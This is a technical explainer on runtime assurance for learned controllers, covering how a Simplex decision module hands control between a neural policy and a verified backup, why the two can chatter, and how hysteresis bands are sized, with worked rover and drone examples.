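# Returning control from a backup controller to a learned policy

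## The learned policy, its backup and the two switching decisions

Runtime assurance lets a controller that nobody has proven safe drive a real machine. A simpler backup controller runs beside it, and a small trusted program gives the backup control of the actuators whenever the first controller is about to bring the machine into a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft among the method's applications.

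Much of the current interest comes from neural networks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error using a numerical reward, can produce a controller that copes with conditions a hand-written control law handles badly. Such a network is usually too complex for a safety proof. Commercial aviation, a strict case, requires evidence that safety constraints hold under every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and this evidence is very hard to provide for a large network.

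A system of this kind must decide when to take control away from the network and when to give it back. Research has concentrated on the first decision. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that relatively little work existed on the second. A poor rule for giving control back can leave a working machine idle or make the two controllers alternate endlessly.

### Three components

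The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, is the best-known form of runtime assurance. It has three components, and the safety argument relies on a different property of each.

The learned policy is the high-performance controller, usually a neural network. Researchers also call it the advanced, neural, performant or primary controller. The safety proof does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance adds to engineers' existing confidence in a controller and does not replace it.

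The safety proof relies on the backup controller, also called the baseline or safety controller. This controller can be very simple. A ground rover's backup may only brake as hard as it can, and the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The proof holds only if the backup takes over while it still has room to act.

At each control step, a fixed interval that is typically a fraction of a second for a robot, the decision module reads the machine's state and the action that the learned policy proposes. It then passes either that action or the backup controller's output to the actuators. Engineers have to verify this module as thoroughly as the backup.

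In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use a reinforcement-learning controller to guide a delivery robot along a planned path on a pavement about 2 m wide, at up to 1 m/s. They require the robot to stay within 1 m of the path for safety. The backup controller is Regulated Pure Pursuit, a conventional path-following algorithm.

The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the three components. Yang, Islam and colleagues assume reliable hardware in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can see the machine's full state, and acknowledge that reconstructing it from partial measurements is prone to error. Everyone who predicts the next state assumes that the model's error stays within known bounds. The trusted software also needs protection from the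 untrusted software, since both may share a computer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that limits interference between them through mechanisms such as cache partitioning and reserved memory bandwidth. The design was tested on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

### The recoverable region

A machine can satisfy every safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but which no controller can stop in time. The decision module therefore cannot wait for a violation, and instead bases its decisions on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on.

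For a rover whose backup only brakes, school physics gives the region. From speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, the rover needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Phan and colleagues call its state recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. A real design adds a margin *m* for sensor error and brakes that take a moment to bite, so the test becomes

distance to nearest obstacle > *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

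Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a rover going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. The same spot on the floor can therefore be recoverable at low speed but not at full speed.

In the general definition, the recoverable region is the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. The definition has no time limit because, as Yang and colleagues explain, nobody can say in advance how long a backup will need to overcome the machine's momentum towards danger, so a guarantee of safety for the next five seconds would not be enough. A rover can meet this requirement easily by stopping and staying stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its backup has to end in something it can repeat indefinitely, such as a loiter circle clear of terrain. A spacecraft's backup can end in a safe orbit.

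The region depends on the backup as well as the machine. If the same rover had a backup that could swerve as well as brake, it could recover from some states where braking alone fails, but the proof would be harder. For most machines, the region also has no formula as simple as the rover's. Yang and colleagues compute a barrier certificate in advance, a function of the state whose sign separates the states that the backup keeps safe from the unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues instead describe simulating the backup from the current state while the machine runs, and accepting the state if the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere already known to be safe, such as at rest.

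### When the backup takes over

To decide whether the backup should take over, the decision module works out where the system could be one control step after applying the learned policy's proposed action. It switches to the backup if any of those states lies outside the recoverable region.

Suppose the rover moves at 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², receives a new command every tenth of a second and keeps a margin of 0.1 m. It needs 1 m to stop, so the recoverable region begins 1.1 m from the obstacle. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the rover will be 0.2 m closer at the next check and will still need 1 m to stop, so the module accepts the proposal only if the obstacle is now more than 1.3 m away. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the rover will reach 2.1 m/s and need 1.10 m to stop, so the obstacle must be more than about 1.41 m away. With the obstacle at 1.35 m, then,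 the module accepts the steady command but switches to the backup if the policy proposes to accelerate. It would accept full braking at any distance down to 1.1 m, the edge of the region. The takeover depends on both the state and the proposed action, and a policy that brakes in good time never triggers it.

The condition has to catch every action that would leave the recoverable region, but it may also catch harmless ones. Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute it:

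- shrink the region by the most the state could change in one step, and take over whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region;
- simulate one step, if the model is deterministic, and check where the system lands;
- compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could be in after that step, and check whether any of it falls outside.

Shrinking the region is cheap, but it ignores what the policy actually proposes and so interrupts it more often than necessary.

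Yang and colleagues show by induction that the system stays safe. It starts in a recoverable state, and the learned policy keeps control only if the system will stay safe until the next check and be recoverable at that check. The backup can therefore take over at every check. The argument does not depend on how good the learned policy is, so it works even when the policy is a neural network.

### The decision module as a two-state machine

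A takeover condition alone gives a switch that moves one way. To move it back, the module needs a return condition, and it needs to remember which controller is in charge, because that determines which condition applies. Phan and colleagues write the logic as a machine with two states, starting with the learned policy in control:

| In charge at the last step | Test at this step | In charge now |
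|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Takeover condition holds | Backup controller |
| Learned policy | Takeover condition does not hold | Learned policy |
| Backup controller | Return condition holds | Learned policy |
| Backup controller | Return condition does not hold | Backup controller |

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) give each robot in a group its own copy of this machine, so one robot can be under its backup while its neighbours stay under their advanced controllers.

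The table does not specify the return condition. The simplest choice is to return control as soon as the takeover condition stops holding. Hobbs and colleagues call a system that does this unlatched. In a latched system, the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as the backup having acted for a fixed time, the machine having reached a particular configuration, or a human operator having looked at the problem and handed control back. Some latched systems require a computer reset under human supervision.

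The F-16's ground-collision system is latched, but only briefly. It releases control when the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain, and its design requirements include ending the manoeuvre as soon as that happens. In May 2016 it recovered an aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The system interrupts a human pilot, who has a strong interest in regaining control.

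### A switch that originally went one way

The original Simplex work addressed a different problem, which was how to upgrade control software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose manager refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the code had taken the process down completely and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old copies outvoted them, and if they upgraded a majority, a bug in the new version could bring the system down.

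Sha and colleagues proposed letting two different controllers coexist, provided that both met the same safety requirements. They called this analytic redundancy and compared it to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which meets the same need as the pressurised cabin by other means. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added bugs of their choice. They reported that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing, and *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) argued for the same approach in real-time control software generally.

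An automatic return had little point in that setting, because a controller that failed was a faulty new version and was best kept out until an engineer had fixed it. The 1995 design could abandon a failed upgrade and restore the old software, but Sha and colleagues describe no test that would let the rejected software regain control automatically, so presumably someone had to install it again. Phan and colleagues say that in the traditional arrangement the backup stays in control forever after a takeover.

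Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, later treated Simplex more broadly, as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. With a one-way switch, the system stays safe but loses those features after the first takeover. A one-way switch also suits a learned policy badly. A network that proposes one bad action near one obstacle may be competent everywhere else, but the switch shuts it out for the rest of the mission, as if the whole program were faulty.

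### Why the learned policy should get control back

A rover that has braked in front of an obstacle is safe but will not reach its destination, and the same is true of a hovering drone. If the learned policy never regains control, the mission ends the first time the backup takes over, unless the backup can finish it.

Using the backup to finish the task undermines the design. The backup is trustworthy because it is simple enough to verify, partly because its only goal is safety. A backup that also had to find a route, keep to a schedule or save fuel would start to resemble the learned policy, which nobody could verify. According to Phan and colleagues, one benefit of a good return rule is that the backup needs no performance objectives, so its designer can concentrate on safety.

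Mehmood and colleagues found a further gain from using a backup that ignores the mission and moves each robot towards safer states as fast as it can. This backup needs less room, so the safety margin can be narrower and the takeover condition looser, which keeps the advanced controller in charge more of the time.

Some backups are more capable, such as the path follower on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, which could complete the delivery by itself. Returning control to the learned policy then serves more to improve performance than to complete the delivery, so the case for a quick return is weaker.

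### One decision is urgent and the other can wait

The takeover check has a hard deadline. If the module misses an unrecoverable action, the backup may no longer be able to save the system by the next check. Yang and colleagues therefore require the module to finish computing the reachable set within one decision period. If the machine is too complex for that, they suggest computing the sets in advance for whole regions of the state space and looking them up at run time. Precomputing under worst-case assumptions about the policy's actions is even faster, but the module then takes control away in many situations where it doesn't need to.

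The return check has no such deadline, because the backup keeps the system safe in the meantime and a late return loses only performance during the delay. The module therefore has time to simulate the learned policy many steps ahead, as Phan and colleagues do in two of their case studies, to wait out a fixed period, as Jäger and colleagues do, or to ask a person. A mistaken return is also less serious than a missed takeover, because the takeover check resumes as soon as the learned policy is in charge, and the worst result is another interruption. Phan and colleagues argue that the choice of return condition does not affect safety at all, provided that control never goes back while the takeover condition holds.

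Waiting under the backup controller is safe only with respect to the dangers that the recoverable region covers. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues count running out of fuel as a safety violation, alongside coming too close to another craft. If a drone's designers left the battery out of the model, the drone cannot hover safely forever, even if it was proved safe under that model. A slow check can also go out of date. If it takes two seconds, its result describes conditions two seconds earlier, which matters little for a rover parked in front of a wall but a good deal for an aircraft circling in traffic. However long the check takes, the module still has to apply the fast takeover test to the current state and the policy's current proposal before it hands over control.

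## Why the two controllers can keep alternating

An unlatched system returns control to the learned policy as soon as the takeover condition stops holding, and no safe rule returns it sooner. But the same boundary then determines both when the backup controller takes over and when it gives control back, so a machine near that boundary may cross it at every check. Engineers call the resulting rapid switching between controllers chattering.

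### A drone in front of a wall

Suppose a learned policy flies a drone straight at a wall at 1 m/s, perhaps because its destination is on the other side. The backup retreats from the wall at the same speed. Every 0.1 s, the decision module measures the distance to the wall. It puts the backup in charge if the distance is below 1.0 m and the policy in charge if it is above 1.0 m. For simplicity, we assume the drone can reverse direction instantly.

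At one check the drone is 1.05 m from the wall and the policy has control. By the next check the policy has flown it to 0.95 m, and the backup takes over. One period later the drone is back at 1.05 m, the takeover condition no longer holds, and the module returns control to the policy. The situation is now the same as it was 0.2 s earlier, so the cycle repeats. Control passes to the backup and back five times a second, and the drone gets no closer to its destination.

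No component has malfunctioned. Every takeover is justified, every return satisfies its condition, and the drone never comes within 0.95 m of the wall, so the system would pass a test that checks only for safety violations.

Faster checks make the chattering worse. With checks every 0.01 s, the drone moves between 0.995 m and 1.005 m and the controllers switch a hundred times a second. As the time between checks shrinks further, the drone approaches a sliding mode, in which it stays on the boundary and the switching rate has no upper limit. Inertia slows the cycle. A drone that can accelerate at 5 m/s² needs 0.2 s to stop and another 0.2 s to get back up to speed, so with checks every 0.1 s it would swing 10 to 20 cm either side of the threshold about once a second.

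The drone is stuck because the two velocities cancel. If the policy flew at an angle, moving 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the backup's retreat would cancel only the motion towards the wall. The drone would move jerkily along the wall at an average of 0.5 m/s and might get round the end of it. A mission can also stall without chattering. If the backup simply stopped the drone at 0.95 m, the drone would stay below the threshold and the policy would never regain control.

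*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, comes close to the single-boundary case. Its decision module runs once every Δ seconds. The backup takes over if some sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. It gives control back once the drone is in a smaller set, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues argue that this return rule avoids oscillation, because the advanced controller then keeps control for at least Δ. But Δ is the interval between checks, so any controller keeps control for that long, including the policy in the wall example. They also warn that a narrow gap between the two boundaries can increase switching. In their drone experiments they chose the largest return set that their rule allows, which by their definitions leaves no gap.

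Their drone still switched rarely. The backups took control 109 times in 104 hours of simulated flight, about once an hour. The advanced controller came mostly from PX4, an open-source autopilot, and it got too close to obstacles by overshooting at high speed. A single boundary produces chattering only if the policy keeps heading for it, and presumably this controller's route led away from the obstacle once the backup had moved the drone clear.

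### Opposed controllers, noisy readings and repeated mistakes

In the wall example, the policy flies the drone towards the wall and across the boundary, and the backup then flies it back. Better sensors would not help, since the readings are already perfect. Moving the two thresholds apart would lengthen each trip and make the switches less frequent, but the drone would still fly back and forth in front of the wall. The cycle ends only when the policy chooses a different route, or when the module withholds control from the policy because it can predict that the policy will head for the wall again.

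Noise can cause alternation even when both controllers would keep the machine still. Suppose the drone hovers at the threshold, 1.0 m from the wall, and its distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Half of the readings fall below the threshold, so with ten checks a second, control switches about five times a second. False takeovers become much rarer farther from the wall, occurring about once every 16 seconds at 1.05 m and about once every four days at 1.10 m. A gap between the thresholds several times larger than the noise therefore prevents almost all alternation of this kind.

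Some backups hold a machine right at the switching threshold, where noise matters most. Control Global's *Ensuring the right controller is in charge* describes a furnace in which two controllers share one fuel valve. The main controller keeps the heated fluid at 430 °F. If the furnace tubes rise above 600 °F, a second controller takes over and holds them at that limit, which keeps the fluid as hot as safety permits. Control Global warns that, with the tubes at the threshold, a noisy reading will make the system chatter between the two controllers. The furnace has no learned policy, but a drone backup that held its distance at exactly 1.0 m would have the same weakness. The two furnace controllers can also oppose each other. While the fluid is too cool, the main controller will add fuel as soon as it regains control, which will push the tubes over the limit again.

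A learned policy can make the two controllers alternate even without sensor noise. The takeover test depends on the policy's proposed action as well as the measurements, and a network's output may change abruptly from one step to the next. In the earlier example, the rover 1.35 m from an obstacle could safely hold its speed but not accelerate. If the policy switched back and forth between those two commands, the module's decision would switch with them.

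The controllers can also alternate over a longer timescale when the policy repeats a mistake. The backup brings the machine well clear of danger, and the policy regains control and continues its mission. If its weights stay fixed, the policy has not learned from the takeover, so when it meets the same situation it proposes the same unsafe action. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone visiting points in a walled area. Its route planner had no information about the walls and sometimes chose points very close to them. Each time, the backup flew the drone back to the middle of the area, about as far from every wall as it could get. This did not prevent the next takeover, because the planner still had no information about the walls. A persistent fault, such as a blocked sensor, has the same effect.

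Phan and colleagues show that changing the policy can stop this alternation. They deliberately undertrained a network that controls insulin delivery for a simulated diabetes patient, and retrained it whenever the backup was in charge. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The starting conditions varied at random throughout, so the improvement probably came from the retraining and not from easier runs.

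### What the alternation costs

In the wall example, every switch changes the drone's commanded velocity by 2 m/s within 0.1 s. Following that command would require accelerating at 20 m/s², about twice gravity, and the command reverses 36,000 times an hour. Real motors could not keep up, and much of their effort would produce vibration, heat and wear.

People notice abrupt switching too. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) notes that passengers feel sudden changes in a car's speed as jerks. It also cites earlier work on a heart pacemaker whose two controllers set different heart rates. A sudden jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute can make the patient dizzy. Chattering would subject the passenger or patient to these changes repeatedly.

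Ramakrishna and colleagues avoid the jump by never switching completely. Their small remote-controlled car, DeepNNCar, steers by a weighted average of a neural network's command and a conventional lane follower's. The network usually has a weight of 0.95 on straights and 0.80 in curves. At 0.65 m/s the car left the track three times in ten laps, less often than with either controller alone. However, averaging a command that is proven safe with one that isn't loses the safety proof, and the researchers recommend blending only for systems that can tolerate an occasional violation. Running both controllers and computing the weights also lengthened the car's average control cycle from about 80 to 130 ms.

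A stalled mission does less visible damage. The drone in front of the wall drains its battery without delivering anything, but its safety monitor reports no violation. If nobody counts the switches between controllers, an operator may take a long time to learn why the drone is late.

Jäger and colleagues note that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller would be stable on its own. A later section gives a numerical example. In a Simplex system, the takeover check limits the damage. Yang and colleagues' inductive safety argument holds for any pattern of switching, so if its assumptions are true, the system's growing swings cannot leave the recoverable region. The swings can still become large inside that region, and a delivery robot that veers from one edge of its permitted strip to the other does its job poorly.

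One of those assumptions is that every takeover works, which is harder to achieve in practice. During the same 104 hours of simulated flight, Desai and colleagues recorded 34 crashes. In each crash, the decision module had sent the command to switch, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough. Roughly a quarter to a third of takeovers ended in a crash, depending on whether the 109 takeovers include these 34. They believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes.

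Simplex designs on real hardware also take shortcuts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a module that guards an inverted pendulum by checking where the pendulum is now. Because computing time was short, the module does not predict where the next command will bring it. The paper acknowledges that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery, though this never happened in the experiments. Every takeover is another chance for such a shortcut to fail, and a system that chatters makes thousands of takeovers an hour. The claim by Phan and colleagues that the return condition does not affect safety therefore holds only if every takeover succeeds.

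### Alternation on real and simulated machines

Researchers often mention frequent switching as something to avoid, but they seldom publish how often it happened.

| System | Hardware or simulation | Switching reported | Reason for the takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone, Desai and colleagues | Simulation for the counts; also flown on a real 3DR Iris quadcopter | 109 takeovers in 104 hours; no count of returns | Overshoot at high speed, among others |
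| Rover among obstacles, Phan and colleagues | Simulation | Takeovers in 456 of 10,000 runs; no count per run | Unrecoverable actions by a trained network |
| Drone in a walled area, Shivakumar and colleagues | Simulation | Takeovers near walls; no count | Planner without information about the walls |
| Husky delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues | Simulation, plus one filmed real-world run | Individual takeovers; no count | Undertrained policy swinging across the path |
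| Inverted pendulum, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* | Hardware | One takeover and return shown; no count | A push |
| Scout Mini rover, same paper | Hardware | Several speed restrictions in one run; no count | Network driving at twice its normal top speed |

The Scout Mini rover is the clearest example of alternation on a real machine, although its backup restricts the policy more often than it replaces it. As the rover approaches a wall or obstacle, the backup limits its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s. If the rover gets closer still, the backup stops it until a human operator acknowledges the stop. The network's own top speed is 1 m/s, so the two limits have no effect in normal driving. To imitate a cyber-attack, the researchers doubled the network's output. The rover then wove from side to side along a corridor about 2 m wide. It triggered the first limit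 in the bends and again on the straight, where it also briefly triggered the second. Each limit ended when the rover moved away from the wall, but the network was still steering and the weaving continued. The researchers think this happened because the network had never driven that fast in training, which makes this a repeated mistake. The rover still finished the 20 m course without a safety stop. A backup that took over the steering each time might have interrupted the run much more.

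The Husky's policy made a similar mistake in simulation. Jäger and colleagues deliberately stopped its training early, and it swung back and forth across the planned path even on a nearly straight stretch. About 70 seconds into one run, the robot crossed the path at an angle of roughly 30 degrees and the backup took over. The average speeds suggest that this was not an isolated case. On a square track, the undertrained policy averaged 0.81 m/s alone and the backup 0.49 m/s. Together they averaged 0.50 m/s, so the backup probably drove most of the way. This would happen if the policy got into trouble soon after each return, but a few long takeovers could produce the same average.

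The published totals also leave unclear how often the controllers alternated. In the 456 rover runs with a takeover that Phan and colleagues report, the backup was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds a run. That could be one long recovery per run or dozens of short ones. Desai and colleagues count the times a backup averted a potential failure, so several quick handovers at one obstacle may appear as a single takeover. One flight they plot has several takeovers on a short course of four waypoints.

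A log of the time and place of each switch would answer most questions about why the controllers keep alternating. If the controllers are working against each other, the switches come at regular intervals in one place. If noise is the cause, the switches are irregular and the machine barely moves. If the policy keeps repeating a mistake, it runs for longer before each switch to the backup, and each run ends in the same kind of situation. The decision module already has the data for this log.

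## Separate thresholds for takeover and return

The usual remedy for chattering is to make the return condition stricter than the takeover condition. The decision module rates the machine's safety with a single number, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the value of a barrier certificate or a learned estimate of risk. If higher numbers are safer, the backup takes over when the number falls below one threshold and gives control back when it rises above a second, higher one. Between the two thresholds, the current controller stays in charge. Engineers call this gap a hysteresis band. A household thermostat uses one when it turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so the boiler doesn't start and stop every few seconds at 20 °C.

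The idea of separate thresholds is older than learned policies. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, lists hysteresis among the basic ways of switching between controllers. In one of his examples, a module switches among several controllers to stabilise a system that no smooth, unchanging control law can stabilise. Each controller has its own region of states and keeps control until the state leaves that region. The regions overlap, so when the state leaves one it is already inside another, and chattering cannot occur. A hysteresis band is such an overlap between the policy's region and the backup's.

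### Calculating the width

Designers often choose the width by experiment. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the inverted pendulum's backup keeps control until the pendulum is close to equilibrium, and the researchers found a suitable limit for "close" by trial. A designer can also calculate a width that guarantees the policy a minimum time *T* in control after each return. If the safety measure is distance, four things can use up the band during that time:

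- The machine may head for the obstacle at the fastest possible closing speed *v*, which uses up *vT*.
- The takeover test looks one control period *dt* ahead, which adds *v*·*dt*.
- Readings may arrive late. If the reading that permits the return is up to *d* seconds old and a later one is fresh, the obstacle may have come *vd* closer than the time between the two checks suggests. A constant delay ages both readings equally and cancels out.
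- Readings contain noise. If each can be wrong by up to *n*, the first may be *n* too high and the later one *n* too low, which adds 2*n*.

The band therefore has to satisfy

width ≥ *v*(*T* + *dt* + *d*) + 2*n*.

Suppose a drone flies at up to 1 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s and delays of up to 0.05 s. Its distance sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the designer allows for errors of up to five standard deviations, or 10 cm. To guarantee the policy one second in control, the band must be 1.15 + 0.2 = 1.35 m wide. Noise and delay account for only 0.25 m of that.

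The formula needs a fixed top speed. Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, prove a version for systems whose speed depends on their state. At least τ seconds pass between any two switches if the takeover and return regions are everywhere at least

τ · |*f*| · e^(*L*τ)

apart. The condition must hold for both controllers. |*f*| is the speed at which the state is moving when a controller gives up control, and *L* limits how much that speed can differ between neighbouring states. The exponential factor allows for the state having moved faster earlier on. With constant speed, *L* is zero and the condition reduces to speed times time.

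They also show that a band with positive width everywhere doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches. In one example, the two thresholds get closer together as the system moves outwards, and although they never meet, the time between switches shrinks towards zero. In another, the band widens as the system speeds up, and at least 0.25 s passes between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives a similar minimum time from a band whose width varies with the state.

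A neural network makes the theorem harder to use. Its output can change sharply between neighbouring states, so *L* may be very large and the guaranteed time very short. The theorem also assumes that the module checks continuously. Wintz and Sanfelice warn that with periodic checks the system can leave the safe set before the module reacts. To prevent this after a return, they place the return region farther from the unsafe states than the system can travel between checks.

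### The rover's return rule

Phan and colleagues use a band of this kind for their simulated rover, which has 32 distance sensors around its rim. The backup gives control back when the shortest reading, l_min, satisfies

l_min ≥ m·v_max·dt + d_safe + d_br_max + ε.

The terms on the right are:

- m·v_max·dt = 5 × 0.8 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.4 m, the farthest the rover can travel in five control steps;
- d_safe = 0.2 m, the distance it must always keep from obstacles;
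- d_br_max = 0.2 m, its braking distance from top speed;
- ε = 0.01 m, the most that an obstacle can protrude unseen between two sensors' lines of sight.

The return therefore needs 0.81 m of clearance. The takeover condition uses the rover's actual speed and the clearance it would have after the next step. At top speed, the condition holds if that clearance would be less than 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. The band is 0.4 m wide, as the formula above gives for *T* = 0.4 s with no delay or noise.

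Suppose the policy regains control exactly 0.81 m from the obstacle and immediately drives straight towards it at top speed, getting 0.08 m closer with each step. At the fourth check after the return, the rover is 0.49 m away, and the next step will bring it to 0.41 m, which the takeover condition still allows. At the fifth check, the next step would bring it to 0.33 m, so the backup takes over, half a second after the return. In general, the predicted clearance at the *k*th check after the return is at least 0.41 + (m − *k* − 1) × 0.08 m. This cannot fall below 0.41 m while *k* is at most m − 1, so the backup cannot take over at the first m − 1 checks. If the rover is at rest when the policy regains control, the takeover comes later because the rover first has to accelerate. At its maximum acceleration of 1.6 m/s², the backup takes over after 0.7 s.

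The rule assumes that obstacles stand still. If a pedestrian walked towards the rover at 1.4 m/s, the two would close at 2.2 m/s. Five steps would then require 1.1 m instead of 0.4 m, and the designer would have to move the takeover threshold outwards as well.

Phan and colleagues also give a general rule for any system in which the designer can define a distance *d* between states. Control should return when the current state *s* is more than a chosen distance ε from every state *s*′ in which the policy's own action would trigger a takeover. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the rover's rule.) They print the condition as

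sup { d(s, s′) : the policy triggers a takeover in s′ } > ε.

The supremum, sup, is almost certainly a misprint for the infimum, which gives the distance from a point to the nearest part of a set. The supremum gives the distance to the farthest such state, so a rover right beside one wall would qualify for a return if another wall were far away. The rover's own rule uses the shortest sensor reading, so it avoids this error.

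### How much the exact width matters

Phan and colleagues say in one sentence that their systems' behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact margin, and conclude that choosing one is not difficult. They don't say which margins they tried or how often the controllers switched with each, and the only setting they list for the rover is m = 5. The backup took over in fewer than 5% of the rover's runs, and the return rule applied only in those, so averages over all runs would hide most of the margin's effect. The policy was also retraining during takeovers, which could have reduced repeat takeovers whatever the margin.

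In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) combine a path-following robot's distance from the path and its heading error into one energy-like number, *V*. The value *V* = *c* marks the edge of an ellipse around the path-following state, inside which the backup provably brings the robot back to the path. The backup returns control when *V* ≤ α*c*. The researchers injected steering faults in simulation and tested α at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with ten runs for each setting.

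The choice of α had no consistent effect. With a takeover test that predicted ten steps ahead, the robot's mean deviation under the backup varied across the values of α by about 7 cm for one version of the backup and by less than 1 cm for the other. The takeover test mattered far more, as lengthening its prediction from one step to 15 reduced the largest deviation from 1.8–3.3 m to less than 0.5 m.

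However, these runs all had a band, even at α = 1, because takeover depends on a separate recoverable region that is larger than the ellipse. Reducing α to 0.8 also shrinks the ellipse by only about 11% in each direction, because *V* grows with the square of the error. Jäger and colleagues introduced α to prevent chattering but do not report the number of switches at each value. They suggest that the large recoverable region may prevent chattering without α, and leave the question to future work.

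A band between the two thresholds prevents alternation only when both tests depend on the same quantity, as one incident on the real robot shows. The navigation software replanned the path, which made the estimated curvature jump, and the backup took over. The takeover test uses the curvature but the return test doesn't, so the return condition already held and the backup gave up control after a single 50 ms control period. That was the right outcome for a false alarm, but if the curvature estimate had kept jumping, the controllers would have kept alternating.

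Engineers sometimes omit the band with conventional industrial controllers. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) says that noisy measurements can cause chattering, but that a band or a limit on switching frequency is usually unnecessary if the controllers have good anti-windup. Anti-windup stops an idle controller's accumulated error from growing while another controller is in charge. This smooths the change of command at a switch, but it would not help when the policy and the backup would move the machine in opposite directions.

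### The drone at the wall again

In the earlier wall example, the policy flew a drone towards a wall at 1 m/s, the backup flew it away at the same speed, and both thresholds were 1.0 m. If the return threshold moves to 1.5 m and the takeover threshold stays at 1.0 m, the backup still takes over at 0.95 m. At the next check the drone is at 1.05 m, which is no longer far enough for a return, so the backup keeps flying it away until it reaches 1.55 m, 0.6 s after the takeover. The policy then takes another 0.6 s to fly it back to 0.95 m.

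The full cycle now takes 1.2 s instead of 0.2 s, so takeovers fall from 18,000 an hour to 3,000. This puts much less strain on the motors, but the drone gets no closer to its destination.

An even wider band would slow the cycle further but not end it. At these speeds the cycle takes about two seconds per metre of band, so reducing takeovers to one a minute would need a band 30 m wide. A wide band can help if the backup happens to carry the drone somewhere the policy chooses another route. The half-metre band is more than wide enough for sensor noise alone, because the errors are only a few centimetres.

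### When the backup cannot reach the return threshold

A wide band can also keep the policy from regaining control, because some backups cannot raise the safety measure to the return threshold. When a rover brakes as hard as it can, its distance to the obstacle and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The margin between them therefore stays constant from the takeover until the rover stops. If the return requires a larger margin, a backup that only brakes will never give control back unless the obstacle moves.

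This is presumably why the backup controller in Phan and colleagues' design moves the rover again after braking. It picks a random safe direction, turns the rover and drives until the return condition holds. If the rover comes too close to another obstacle first, the controller stops it and picks again.

Even a backup that moves may find no place with enough clearance. The rover is 0.2 m across, so in the middle of a straight corridor it has half the corridor's width minus 0.1 m on each side. The two thresholds then divide corridors into three groups:

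| Corridor width | Can the policy drive down the middle at top speed? | Can it regain control after a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.02 m | No | No |
| 1.02 m to 1.82 m | Yes | No |
| 1.82 m or more | Yes | Yes, near the middle |

In a corridor 1.5 m wide, the policy can drive indefinitely without a takeover. But if it swerves once, the backup takes over and cannot give control back anywhere in the corridor. The rover then depends on random moves to find its way out. Even in a corridor 2 m wide, the policy can regain control only when the rover is within 9 cm of the centre line. Phan and colleagues tested their rover in a field 10 m across with 12 round obstacles, where it could usually find open space.

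The sensors' range also limits m. They detect obstacles up to 2 m away and read 2 m when they detect nothing. With m = 20, the return rule would require a reading of 2.01 m, which is impossible, so the policy would never regain control, even in an empty field.

Reducing m narrows the band but allows another takeover sooner after a return. With m = 2, the return needs 0.57 m of clearance and works in corridors as narrow as 1.34 m, but the backup controller could take over again after 0.2 s. Alternatively, the trusted software could limit the policy's speed for a while after each return. At 0.4 m/s, the rover's braking distance is 0.05 m and it covers 0.2 m in five steps. The return then needs 0.46 m of clearance, which a corridor 1.12 m wide provides.

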